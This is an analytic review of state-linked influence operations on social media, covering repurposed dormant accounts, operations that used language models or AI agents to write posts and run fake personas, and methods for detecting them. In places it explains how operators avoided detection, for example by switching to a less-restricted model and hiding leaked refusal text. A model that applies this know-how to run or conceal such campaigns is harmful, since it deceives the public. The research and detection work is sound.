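In its second statement, in late August 2026, X said it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Those 200 accounts complained about electricity prices, strain on the power grid and data-centre companies getting rich at consumers' expense. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) reports that at least two of the sample images had already appeared in an OpenAI report in June.

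The 200 accounts that attracted all the attention were 0.1% of the total. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about who ran the accounts, how they were tied to China, how many people they reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. X didn't give registration dates either. The accounts could have been years old, or a few weeks old like most of the core accounts of 2020, so X's statement is not evidence for or against the use of dormant accounts.

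### Why caught networks are a poor sample

Takedown reports cover only detected networks, which probably makes old accounts look rarer than they are. Twitter once required stronger evidence before it disabled an older account, and accounts registered in bulk are easier to link to one another. Operators also tend to replace lost accounts with new ones, so a network will look young after several rounds of suspensions. Stanford FSI saw this in the 2022 spam, where registration dates clustered in the most recent month or so.

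Criminal cases provide evidence that doesn't depend on a platform's detectors. Zhang describes US charges from 2023 against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, who allegedly created thousands of fake personas. Investigators obtained a guide to making and maintaining the accounts, and prosecutors said the unit rewarded officers who ran several personas without being detected. This suggests the officers built accounts themselves, though it doesn't rule out that they also bought some.

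Attribution is harder to check than behaviour. Uren and colleagues had to assume that Twitter had correctly attributed the accounts to the Chinese state, because they had no access to the evidence. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, warn that a sophisticated operator can manipulate the technical signs of location, and that a location doesn't prove a government is involved. Even the choice of accounts can be doubtful. One Russian set that Twitter released in 2021 included an American activist and a Russian academic, both real people. The Stanford researchers couldn't see why Twitter had included these two, and excluded them from their analysis.

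The size of a network is also a poor guide to its effect. DiResta and colleagues studied six networks, three with technical links to China and three to Iran, that had tweeted about the 2022 US midterm elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (about 84%) got no likes, though retweets may inflate that share, since people normally like the original post. The largest network had 1,872 accounts, some dating back to 2009, and its few posts about American elections got little engagement. An Iran-linked network with only 16 accounts got about 1.36 million likes. Its most popular persona had joined a community of liberal activists who follow one another and share one another's posts.

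### The loss of shared data

Twitter released the data on those six networks on 26 October 2022. Elon Musk bought the company the next day, and its routine disclosures stopped. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory, an outside research group, published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Sometimes the observatory disagreed with a platform's description of a network or found that the network had received almost no attention. It could also follow an operation onto other platforms, which a single company can't easily do.

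SC Media reported that the data sets Twitter and Meta used to share left out the technical details of their investigations. But the data sets did include registration dates and old tweets, which researchers used to discover that @Licuwangxiaoyua had been silent for ten years. X's 2026 statements include no similar data.

Cooperation between companies may have weakened too. Meta published the names of 90 suspect X accounts in November 2023, but X had removed only four by mid-February. It suspended 81 more about 12 days after The Washington Post reported on the delay. Stanford FSI says X may have disagreed with Meta's findings or been unable to confirm them.

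Outsiders have regained a little of the information they lost through X's "About this account" panel. Domino Theory used it to find dozens of accounts listed as "based in" mainland China that share flattering stories about Xinjiang. These accounts probably have official access, since ordinary users there need a VPN to reach X, which would make them appear to be somewhere else. Twitter described much the same clue in 2019, but now anyone can look it up for accounts that X hasn't removed.

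## How operations that used language models were found

The operators of the networks that Twitter disclosed between 2019 and 2022 could not use ChatGPT to write their posts. Since 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have exposed operations in which a language model wrote posts, invented personas or ran whole accounts. These operations were found despite their fluent writing. Some published the model's error messages by mistake. Others had accounts with matching registration dates or posted during office hours, and several were discovered because of what their operators typed into the chatbot.

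### Error messages in public posts

Yang and Menczer (2023) described one of the first large cases in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. ChatGPT's refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model", so the researchers searched Twitter for such phrases. Many results came from people quoting the chatbot or joking about it, but some came from accounts that posted its output without anyone reading it first. Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts that promoted the same few suspicious websites, and named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites.

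The fox8 accounts used stolen pictures and invented personas. They followed, replied to and retweeted one another so much that they formed a dense cluster, which made them easy to recognise as a group. Yang and Menczer then tried classifiers built to spot machine-written text, but these failed to distinguish the botnet's accounts from human ones. Searching for ChatGPT's refusal messages finds only operators who publish them, so the number of other botnets using ChatGPT at the time can't be estimated from these 1,140 accounts.

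A network studied at Clemson University leaked much more. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) counted at least 686 X accounts in the network, which had posted over 130,000 replies to real users. The political replies supported Donald Trump and other conservative candidates, sometimes against fellow Republicans in primaries. Many other replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look ordinary.

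In May 2024 one of the accounts told a US senator that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, leaked text in the posts pointed to Dolphin, a model that its creator had tuned to refuse fewer requests. Dolphin often added a note on how its reply met the instructions, for example that a post did not mention gambling or Israel. Some posts referred to saving kittens, which makes sense only as part of the instructions that Dolphin's creator had published on a blog. Linvill and Warren could therefore identify the operator's models and some of the instructions from public posts alone. They do not explain how they first found the network, so it may not have been through these leaks.

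These accounts were new, and each started posting soon after it was registered. The earliest post dates from 23 January 2024, although the study's summary gives March as the network's start. Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any earlier members, so hundreds of accounts ran for months without an old registration date to protect them. By mid-September, their posts had received only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical reply still got several dozen views because it appeared under a post people were already reading.

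### Registration dates and office hours

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a similar network with far fewer telltale errors. At least 400 X accounts, whose first posts appeared shortly before the 2024 election, replied to news outlets and influencers with praise for Trump and later for officials in his administration. Alethea cites just one post that looked like a model's error message. When its analysts tried several models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same message word for word. That suggests, but does not prove, that the operator used Gemini for at least some of the posts.

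The name is a play on "copypasta", a block of text that many people copy and paste. In this network a model expressed the same opinion in slightly different words, so a search for identical posts would have missed most of it. Alethea, which sells detection software, reports that its tool detected the coordination mainly from account attributes and posting behaviour, and that the varied wording made the wider network harder to find.

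Most of the accounts shared a registration date with others in the network, and no news event explained the clusters. A few shared a profile picture. The accounts posted only replies, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. Nearly all the activity fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays.

The weekday posting schedule probably reflects the working week of the people running the accounts, as it did for the Hong Kong accounts of 2019. Software can post every day, and a program built to imitate an American user would post on Saturdays too. An operator who noticed the pattern could change it.

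Wording was still of some use once Alethea had grouped the accounts, because the posts shared details that would not look odd in a single post. Posts about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeatedly paired "honest" with "transparent", and several misspelled her first name.

The network's accounts also contradicted each other. After the US Justice Department announced on 7 July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision and others attacked it. Alethea attributes this to the model following the mood of the posts it was answering instead of a fixed script. An operator might also do this on purpose to stir up argument. In either case, a detector that relies on coordinated accounts taking the same side would do badly on this network. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts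 while Alethea was investigating.

In July 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of two internet domains used by a Russian bot farm (*Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, 2024). According to the department, the state broadcaster RT developed the bot farm and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to help create fictitious profiles, many of which posed as Americans, but they registered accounts with email addresses on the two domains. A private email domain links every account registered through it, however well a model writes their biographies. X suspended the accounts that were still active.

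### What an AI company can see

A social media platform can see an account's posts, connections and logins, while the company that runs a chatbot can see the instructions users type (prompts) and any work the operators never publish.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Someone who saw only the finished comments would not have had this evidence.

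The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article called the former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the phrase was almost certainly a bad machine translation. ChatGPT had not written that article. The operators carefully disguised the comments but left clumsy language in the material around them.

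OpenAI found the comments on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, but does not give the number or ages of the social media accounts. AI companies can learn from prompts who is behind a campaign and what they want, but not necessarily how old the accounts that post the output are.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that it called "Dark Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models for campaign content. The internal reports described a research centre that the operators appear to have controlled through a fake persona, "Mia Clark".

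*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. A detector of machine-written text would therefore have found little in that research. The operators exposed themselves through their office paperwork. They also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents.

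An operation's internal reports are a poor guide to its success. Dark Clark's operators told their superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate, so such claims need confirmation from the outlets. OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of a six-category scale that measures how far an operation spreads, the highest rating among the operations it has disrupted. The same OpenAI report covers "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists and also posted comments in bulk.

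Two Chinese campaigns were much less successful. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes a group of ChatGPT users who generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, including some of the images in X's August 2026 disclosure. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* links a second group to a network of probably fake accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the second group's posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put it in Category One, the lowest category. Both campaigns targeted OpenAI's own business, so it had an interest in exposing them, but its low estimate of their reach makes exaggeration less likely.

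Other AI companies make similar discoveries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, a document that a social media platform would never see.

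Each company sees only its own customers, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which OpenAI recognised an operation exposed by Anthropic as the work of an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI could make that connection only because Anthropic had published the details.

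### When operators run the model themselves

An AI company can inspect only the prompts that reach its servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no AI company can see the prompts or ban the user. If the user rents computers from a hosting firm, that firm may have some records, but it has less reason than an AI company to look for propaganda in them.

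The operator of the Digital Yard Signs network switched from OpenAI to Dolphin in June 2024. The number of posts rose sharply from the middle of that month. The switch may have contributed, but the first presidential debate also took place in late June, so the timing doesn't show which caused the increase. After the switch, OpenAI could no longer have monitored the campaign through its prompts, but Linvill and Warren could still track it because the leaks were in the posts.

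In September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used Chinese open-weight models to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting (The Jerusalem Post, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, 2026). The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles and posted. US officials told The New York Times that these campaigns were among the first in which such agents had handled every stage.

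The Iranian campaign had nearly 80,000 followers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), another summary of the investigation. It was probably the network that Meta had announced in August. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers several Iranian operations, and Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that this one had four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US*. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. Both descriptions also mention memes critical of Republicans.

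If the two are the same, the Iranian part of the story involved 35 accounts, not thousands. Those Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,560 followers each, while the Digital Yard Signs accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. A platform has fewer accounts to compare with one another in a small set of personas with an audience than in a network of 686 accounts that post replies.

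IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, bought 10,000 accounts and used agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek to operate them. The agents commented on posts about the coming Israeli election, with some comments supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Co-founder Maor Sellek told The New York Times that the operation was defensive research, that the comments were not very successful and that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked.

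Only 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts worked, so each working account effectively cost ten times its purchase price. The agents could write for all 10,000 at almost no extra expense, but this didn't make the other 9,000 usable. The published summaries don't establish how old the accounts were.

IntelEye's experiment also unintentionally tested the platforms, since Sellek admitted that the company hadn't told them about it and should have. Meta says it detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the operation. It presumably did so without seeing the prompts, which suggests that a platform's own signals can still catch accounts run by agents. But "most" covers only the accounts Meta knows about, and Meta has not said how long they lasted or how many real users it removed by mistake.

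### The operations compared

In the table, a dash marks missing information. The last column gives the evidence that exposed each operation or tied its accounts together.

| Operation | Accounts found | What the model did | Age of accounts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 (2023) | 1,140 | Wrote posts | – | Refusals in posts, dense links between accounts |
| Russian bot farm (2024) | 968 | Helped create profiles | – | Shared email domains |
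| Digital Yard Signs (2024) | At least 686 | Wrote replies | New | Leaked instructions |
| PromptPasta (2025) | At least 400 | Wrote replies | Registered in batches | Registration dates, office hours, reply-only posting |
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs (June 2026) | – | Wrote comments, made images | – | Use of ChatGPT |
| Burke Institute (August 2026) | – | Wrote comments, made logos | – | AI-written posts, then prompts |
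| Iranian personas (August 2026) | 35 | Probably created and ran the accounts | Probably new | – |
| IntelEye (September 2026) | About 1,000 working, of 10,000 bought | Ran the accounts | – | Meta's own detection |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | – | Wrote internal reports, faked documents | – | Use of ChatGPT |
| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | – | Supported fake journalists and mass comments | – | Use of ChatGPT |

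Researchers found fox8 by starting from leaked text, which was also plentiful in the Digital Yard Signs network but nearly absent from PromptPasta. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but operators can prevent these leaks by reading posts before publishing them, so leaked text is unlikely to remain a dependable signal. Registration dates and posting during office hours are harder to correct afterwards because they result from how the operator built and staffed the network.

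The age column is the most relevant to dormant accounts, but it is mostly empty. None of these cases clearly shows a language model writing for an account that had been silent for years. This is only weak evidence that operators avoid using language models with dormant accounts, because a careful operator with a few revived accounts would not leave batch registration dates or unread error messages.

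### X accounts from 2024 to 2026

*More Sophistication, Less Slop* tries to measure how the whole population of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X is changing, which individual cases can't show. It was published by Two Six Technologies, a US contractor that sells services for tracking influence operations. The firm trained machine learning models to find "inauthentic" accounts and compared the results for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

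The accounts halved their posting over the period, with both the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese groups posting at a slower pace. The number of accounts for each country varied between about 5,000 and 11,000, with no major increase, and original posts did not get longer. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six. The share of original posts with an image more than quadrupled for pro-Russian accounts and doubled for pro-Chinese ones. More of the pro-Russian accounts also stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would while asleep.

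Two Six reports an average precision of 86% and an average recall of 83%, so about one in seven flagged accounts was a mistake, and the models missed about one in six of the accounts they were meant to find. These errors nearly cancel out in the totals. If the models flag 10,000 accounts, about 8,600 are correct, and the real number is 8,600 divided by 0.83, or about 10,400. This estimate is valid only if the error rates were the same across X as a whole and in all three years.

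The number of accounts may have grown even if the count stayed flat. An account could qualify for the study by showing automated posting behaviour, so accounts that began posting like people became harder to include. If recall had dropped from 83% to 60% while precision stayed the same, a flat count would mean the true number had risen by about 38%. The shift towards human-like behaviour could also be larger than the study shows, because the study would miss the most convincing accounts.

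A more important limitation is that Two Six excluded deep-cover accounts, which discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China, and burner accounts, which push a single narrative. An account posing as an American that complains only about electricity bills would be out of scope, although one of the Chinese campaigns OpenAI found had that theme. PromptPasta and Digital Yard Signs would mostly be out of scope too. If operators had moved their effort into such accounts, the study would have recorded a decline.

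Two Six concludes that AI is "enabling and motivating" the change. Its evidence for "enabling" is that some of the images are visibly AI-generated and that the accounts use more languages. However, machine translation is much older than ChatGPT, and the Burke Institute's website shows that Russian operators still use bad translations. The share of original posts with images could also have risen partly because accounts made fewer posts without them. If an account drops half of its original posts but keeps all those with images, the share with images doubles without any new images. That could explain the pro-Chinese figure but not the pro-Russian one.

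Operators may plausibly be making their accounts behave more like people because platforms use AI to detect bots, but stricter enforcement of any kind would have the same effect. Even if no operator changed anything, removing the fastest posters would leave a slower group behind. The rise in removals that the NATO centre measured in 2025 would fit this explanation. Posting may also have fallen because the unusually large number of elections held in 2024 were over. To separate these causes, the firm would need to compare accounts known to use language models with similar accounts that don't, or follow the same accounts before and after they started using them.

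The operators' posting volume halved, although language models should have led to more posts if a shortage of writers had been holding them back. The cause is not established, but the drop suggests that keeping accounts running or getting anyone to notice them was the harder problem. The typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers did much better, averaging 17 to 22 reactions per post. In 2026, 72% of their posts contained original content, compared with 10% for the full group, and they supplied much of the material that the other accounts spread.

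Two Six also says that operators are repurposing old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating new ones. The study's public summary gives one example, an account that presented itself as American and shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, during an Armenian election. The account was created in 2024, so it was about two years old at most, and Two Six does not say that it had ever been dormant.

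## Detecting a reawakened account from its own history

When an account changes hands, its earlier history remains until someone deletes it. Investigators can look for a break in that history even if they know nothing about the rest of the network. Some researchers have compared old and new versions of an account's profile, and others have compared its activity at different times. Most of these comparisons don't depend on how well the new owner writes, which matters more now that a language model can do the writing.

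### Comparing the old profile with the new one

Elmas and colleagues first had to reconstruct old profiles. They used the Internet Archive's 1% sample of tweets, which includes each tweet author's profile at the time and, for retweets, the original author's profile as well. Between September 2011 and June 2020, the sample captured 446 million accounts. Every repurposed account the researchers knew of had changed its username, so they examined only the accounts that had done so, about 59 million (13%).

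The researchers needed labelled examples to train a classifier. Randomly chosen username changes were of little use because very few are repurposings and most of the others are trivial. They started instead with accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed campaigns and found 17,220 username changes. Two of the researchers compared profiles from before and after a change and judged whether the account now seemed to belong to someone else. One of them then labelled a larger batch, bringing the totals to 512 repurposings, 910 other changes and 254 cases they couldn't decide.

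Their first classifier relied on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different):

normalised edit distance = edits needed ÷ length of the longer text

The classifier flagged a username change if this distance was above 0.721 for the display name and above 0.742 for the biography.

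Two examples from the researchers' labelling guide show how the name test works. In the first, Jane Doe marries and becomes Jane Brown. This takes four edits and the longer name has ten characters, so the distance is 0.4, well below the threshold. In the second, John Doe, a lawyer, becomes Mohammad Lee, a doctor. This takes eight edits and the longer name has 12 characters, so the distance is 0.67. That is also below the threshold, although the guide lists the change as a clear repurposing. The two names share an "o", an "h", a space and an "e", and a few chance matches lower the distance a lot when names are short.

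The rule had an F1 of 92% on the state-linked accounts. The researchers then ran it on ordinary accounts with at least 5,000 followers and checked 1,000 of those it flagged. They judged 562 to be repurposed and 127 not, and couldn't settle the other 311. Precision is 82% if the unsettled cases are left out, and between 56% and 87% if they are included, depending on how many were repurposed.

Many of the hard cases involved ordinary online behaviour, such as teenage fans renaming themselves after their current favourite pop star, or video-game players changing pseudonyms and teams but still streaming the same game. Two experts comparing both profiles could not decide almost a third of the time, so a classifier trained on their judgments can't be expected to settle such cases either.

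Elmas and colleagues then noticed that innocent users who change everything often leave a trace of the old identity, such as a former username or an email address. Adding features that detect these traces helped more than anything else they tried. The table shows results on the popular accounts.

| Features used | AUC | Repurposed accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distances only | 0.79 | 92.3% | 55.1% |
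| Edit distances and traces of the old identity | 0.88 | 92.7% | 37.4% |
| The same, plus other profile data | 0.88 | 92.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus writing style | 0.85 | 90.5% | 35.5% |

The false positive rate of between 35% and 55% comes from a test on innocent accounts that were unusually hard to classify. The first classifier had already flagged all of them because their names and biographies had changed almost completely. The rate among all Twitter users would be far lower. Still, the false positives are real people whom a platform would wrongly punish, and Elmas and colleagues advise having an expert check every case.

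Writing style is the easiest feature to fake with a language model, since an account's new owner could have the model imitate the previous owner. This classifier would perform almost as well without it. Using style alone, it caught only 36% of the repurposed popular accounts, possibly because a 1% sample contains too few tweets from each account.

Elmas and colleagues ultimately flagged roughly 106,500 accounts, about 7% of the 1.57 million popular accounts they checked, all of which were active in the first half of 2020. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended a fifth of the flagged accounts, and another 7.3% had been deleted. The researchers add the two together and say that the 28% removal rate confirms the accounts were inauthentic. That claim is too strong, because some owners may have deleted their own accounts, and the researchers give no removal rate for similar accounts they didn't flag.

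YouTube's permanent channel identifiers let Cuevas and colleagues measure repurposing more directly. They recorded the details of about 1.4 million channels around the start of 2025 and checked them again in late March. They estimate that 0.25% had taken on an unrelated identity in those three months. This isn't comparable with the 7% on Twitter, which covers up to nine years and only popular accounts. They used a language model to label most of the channels, after people had worked out the definition on small samples. Those people disagreed about dormant channels, among other things.

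Both methods look for a new name, so they miss a buyer who keeps the old one. Elmas and colleagues found 43 Russian troll accounts that had begun as apolitical personal profiles and later added a political stance, along with details such as "Christian" or "Black". They call this stealthy and potentially malicious, but they don't count it as repurposing because the account still claims to be the same person.

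### Long silences and deleted posts

Dormancy predicted repurposing in only one of the two data sets. Among accounts from state-backed campaigns, about 83% of ordinary username changes appear to have come within three months of the previous snapshot, compared with about 34% of repurposings. Among popular accounts, the shares were 68% and 69%.

This study measures dormancy as the time between two snapshots, which is only a rough guide to how long an account was silent. An account that tweets once a day has a 40% chance of being absent from a 1% sample for three months, so it can look dormant while posting daily. An abandoned popular account can also look active if strangers keep retweeting its old posts, because the retweets keep adding fresh copies of its profile to the sample. This may partly explain why the pattern disappeared among popular accounts. A platform could measure the silence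 exactly because it has the complete record.

Deletion distinguished the groups better, with old tweets disappearing in 32% of repurposings and 5% of other username changes. Both shares are probably too low, because new posts can hide the loss of old ones. If a new owner deletes 150 tweets and posts 200 before the next snapshot, the total rises by 50 and nothing seems to be missing. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) compared estimates of this kind with the deletion notices that Twitter sent to paying customers, and found the estimates 34% to 45% too low on average.

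Deletion alone is weak evidence because so many people delete posts. Over 30 days in spring 2021, Torres-Lugo and colleagues recorded about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts, not counting accounts that deleted fewer than ten tweets a day. About 68% of the accounts reached ten deletions on only one of the 30 days. People who occasionally clear out old posts may just be protecting their privacy, so the researchers concentrated on accounts that deleted in very large volumes or very often. A buyer who wipes an account once would look like the privacy-minded majority. The wipe becomes suspicious only when it coincides with something else, such as a new name.

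Some accounts constantly delete tweets while they build an audience. *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020) examines schemes in which users agree to follow one another. The accounts that organised these schemes deleted at least 420 tweets a day on average, compared with 1 to 1.6 for a typical user. Elmas and colleagues saw signs of such schemes in accounts that were later repurposed. In their labelled data, 81 repurposed accounts had used the hashtag #FF, for "Follow Friday", compared with nine of the other accounts.

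### Measuring a change in behaviour

A buyer who keeps the old name may still use the account differently. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for such changes. Like *TRACE-Bot*, the detector turns an account's history into a string of letters, with T for an original post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and further symbols for long pauses. A second string records whether each post contained text, a link, a hashtag, an image or a mention. Neither string includes the words of the posts.

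The researchers cut the strings into segments and measured how much the segments differed. They tried starting a new segment after every long pause, every week or every four symbols. They compared each segment either with the one just before it or with everything before it.

One of the two measures, cosine distance, depends on how often each symbol occurs. Suppose the student's cycling account once produced the segment TTpT, and under its new owner it produces rrrT. In a simplified version that counts single letters, the numbers of T, r and p are (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0). Multiplying the matching counts and adding the products gives 3 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3. Treated as vectors, both lists have length √10, so the cosine similarity is 3 ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.3 and the distance is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The segments TTpT and TpTT would have a distance of 0, because this measure ignores order.

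The other measure does take order into account. Normalised compression distance (NCD) uses a compression program, like those that make zip files, to test whether two segments share patterns. If C(x) is the compressed size of segment x, and xy is the two segments joined together, then:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose x compresses to 40 bytes and y to 50. If they share many patterns, the joined string might compress to 55 bytes, giving a distance of (55 − 40) ÷ 50 = 0.3. If they share almost none, it might compress to 88 bytes, giving 0.96.

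For each account, the researchers sort the distances into ten ranges for actions and ten for content. A classifier then uses the resulting 20 numbers to find the most similar labelled accounts. Most human accounts had distances between 0.1 and 0.3, so people's behaviour varied a little from one segment to the next but rarely changed completely. Bots' distances were often much smaller or much larger.

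This table compares the method's F1 with that of competing methods. A dash means the researchers didn't compare the two on that test.

| Test | Behaviour change | Botometer | Shared retweets | Shared hashtags | Synchronised activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots and humans | 0.86 | 0.92 | – | – | – |
| 32 state-backed campaigns (average) | 0.88 | – | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| The fox8 botnet | 0.94 | – | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

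The bot detector Botometer did better on ordinary bots, but it uses more than 1,000 features covering the profile, text, contacts and timing. A score of 0.86 from only 20 numbers suggests that behavioural change is very informative.

The result for state-backed campaigns looks best, but the researchers tested each account with a classifier that had seen the labels of the other accounts. This is like looking for one more member of a network that investigators have already mostly exposed. It doesn't show that the method would discover a new campaign, and the researchers found that patterns of change differ a lot between campaigns.

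Second, the average gives every campaign the same weight. Behaviour change outperformed all three rival methods in 24 of the 32 campaigns, but it did worse than the shared-retweet method in each of the four largest. Big operations that amplify the same posts are easy to find through those posts. Behaviour change was most useful where the accounts had few retweets in common, as a small set of carefully run personas probably would.

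The fox8 test is the only one in the study that involves a botnet known to have used ChatGPT. The bots' actions changed in much the same way as those of human accounts, but the kinds of content they posted varied more. The human accounts came from collections made between about 2017 and 2019, whereas Yang and Menczer described fox8 in 2023. Some of the near-perfect score for synchronised activity may therefore only reflect that the two groups were posting in different years.

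None of these tests used accounts labelled as reawakened, although Ariyarathne and colleagues mention sudden activity after a long dormancy as an example of what their method could flag. Some of their choices would make such accounts hard to catch. For bot detection they used at most the 300 most recent tweets, so once a new owner has posted 300 times, the sample contains none of the old behaviour. A single change of owner can also be hard to detect if the detector compares each segment only with the previous one. If 300 posts form 75 segments, the handover affects just one of 74 distances. Comparing each segment with the whole earlier history should work better, because the new owner's posts would keep differing from it for some time.

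The length of the silence hardly affects this method, because ten years without a post would add at most one pause symbol to the string. The method relies on whether the account behaves differently afterwards.

### Detectors trained on known trolls

Another approach is to learn how known trolls behave and look for other accounts that do the same. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues did this in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022), using 342 Russian troll accounts and 1,981 ordinary users who had discussed the 2016 US election on Twitter. They recorded what each account did (tweeted, retweeted, replied to or mentioned someone, or stayed silent) and what feedback it received. A neural network classified 200-step stretches of this record as troll-like or not. An account's "Troll Score" is the share of its stretches classified as troll-like.

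The method separated trolls from users with an AUC of 91%. Without feedback, the AUC for classifying individual stretches fell from about 99% to about 82%. Most trolls kept tweeting or retweeting regardless of the response, while ordinary users were more likely to join in discussions. About 10% of the trolls had a Troll Score of 0.5 or less, so some of them behaved much like ordinary users.

The AUC dropped to 80% on 145 accounts from various state-backed campaigns around the 2020 US election. Two detectors that used the accounts' text did far better in both tests. Ezzeddine and colleagues say this is probably because Russian trolls made mistakes typical of non-native speakers, which language models can now correct.

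*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) applied a similar idea to Reddit, using 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and about 12,000 ordinary users from 2015 to 2018. Its best behavioural model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for ordinary users) of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a model that used the text. With only an account's first three actions as input, the scores were 91.4% and 74.2%. New trolls tended to start several threads in quick succession, while new ordinary users usually began by replying to others.

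The most recent study in this line is Tian and Rizoiu's *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026). They trained models on the agency's Twitter accounts, with no labelled Reddit examples, and tested them on its Reddit accounts. The models' only inputs were when each account acted and whether it posted, replied or reposted.

| Test | Measure | Behaviour | Best text model |
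|---|---|---|---|
| Russian trolls on Twitter, 2016 (Ezzeddine and colleagues) | AUC | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| Several campaigns on Twitter, 2020 (Ezzeddine and colleagues) | AUC | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Russian trolls on Reddit (Schneider and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Trained and tested on Reddit (Tian and Rizoiu) | AUC | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit (Tian and Rizoiu) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.81 |

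Behaviour had a clear advantage only when the detector was used on a platform it wasn't trained on, or had very few actions to analyse. Otherwise text did about as well or better. The trolls in these tests were active no later than 2020, before language models were widely available, so the text scores probably overstate how well text detectors would work today. The behavioural scores may also be out of date if software now runs the accounts.

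Tian and Rizoiu also show that a model with a good AUC can still perform poorly once a threshold is set. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary Reddit users, their models caught between 43% and 74% of the Russian accounts, depending on the features and type of model. At a 1% false alarm rate, the models based on posting hours and weekly schedule caught 9% or 47%, depending on the model. A threshold chosen on Reddit also didn't work on Twitter, where it flagged 99% of ordinary accounts.

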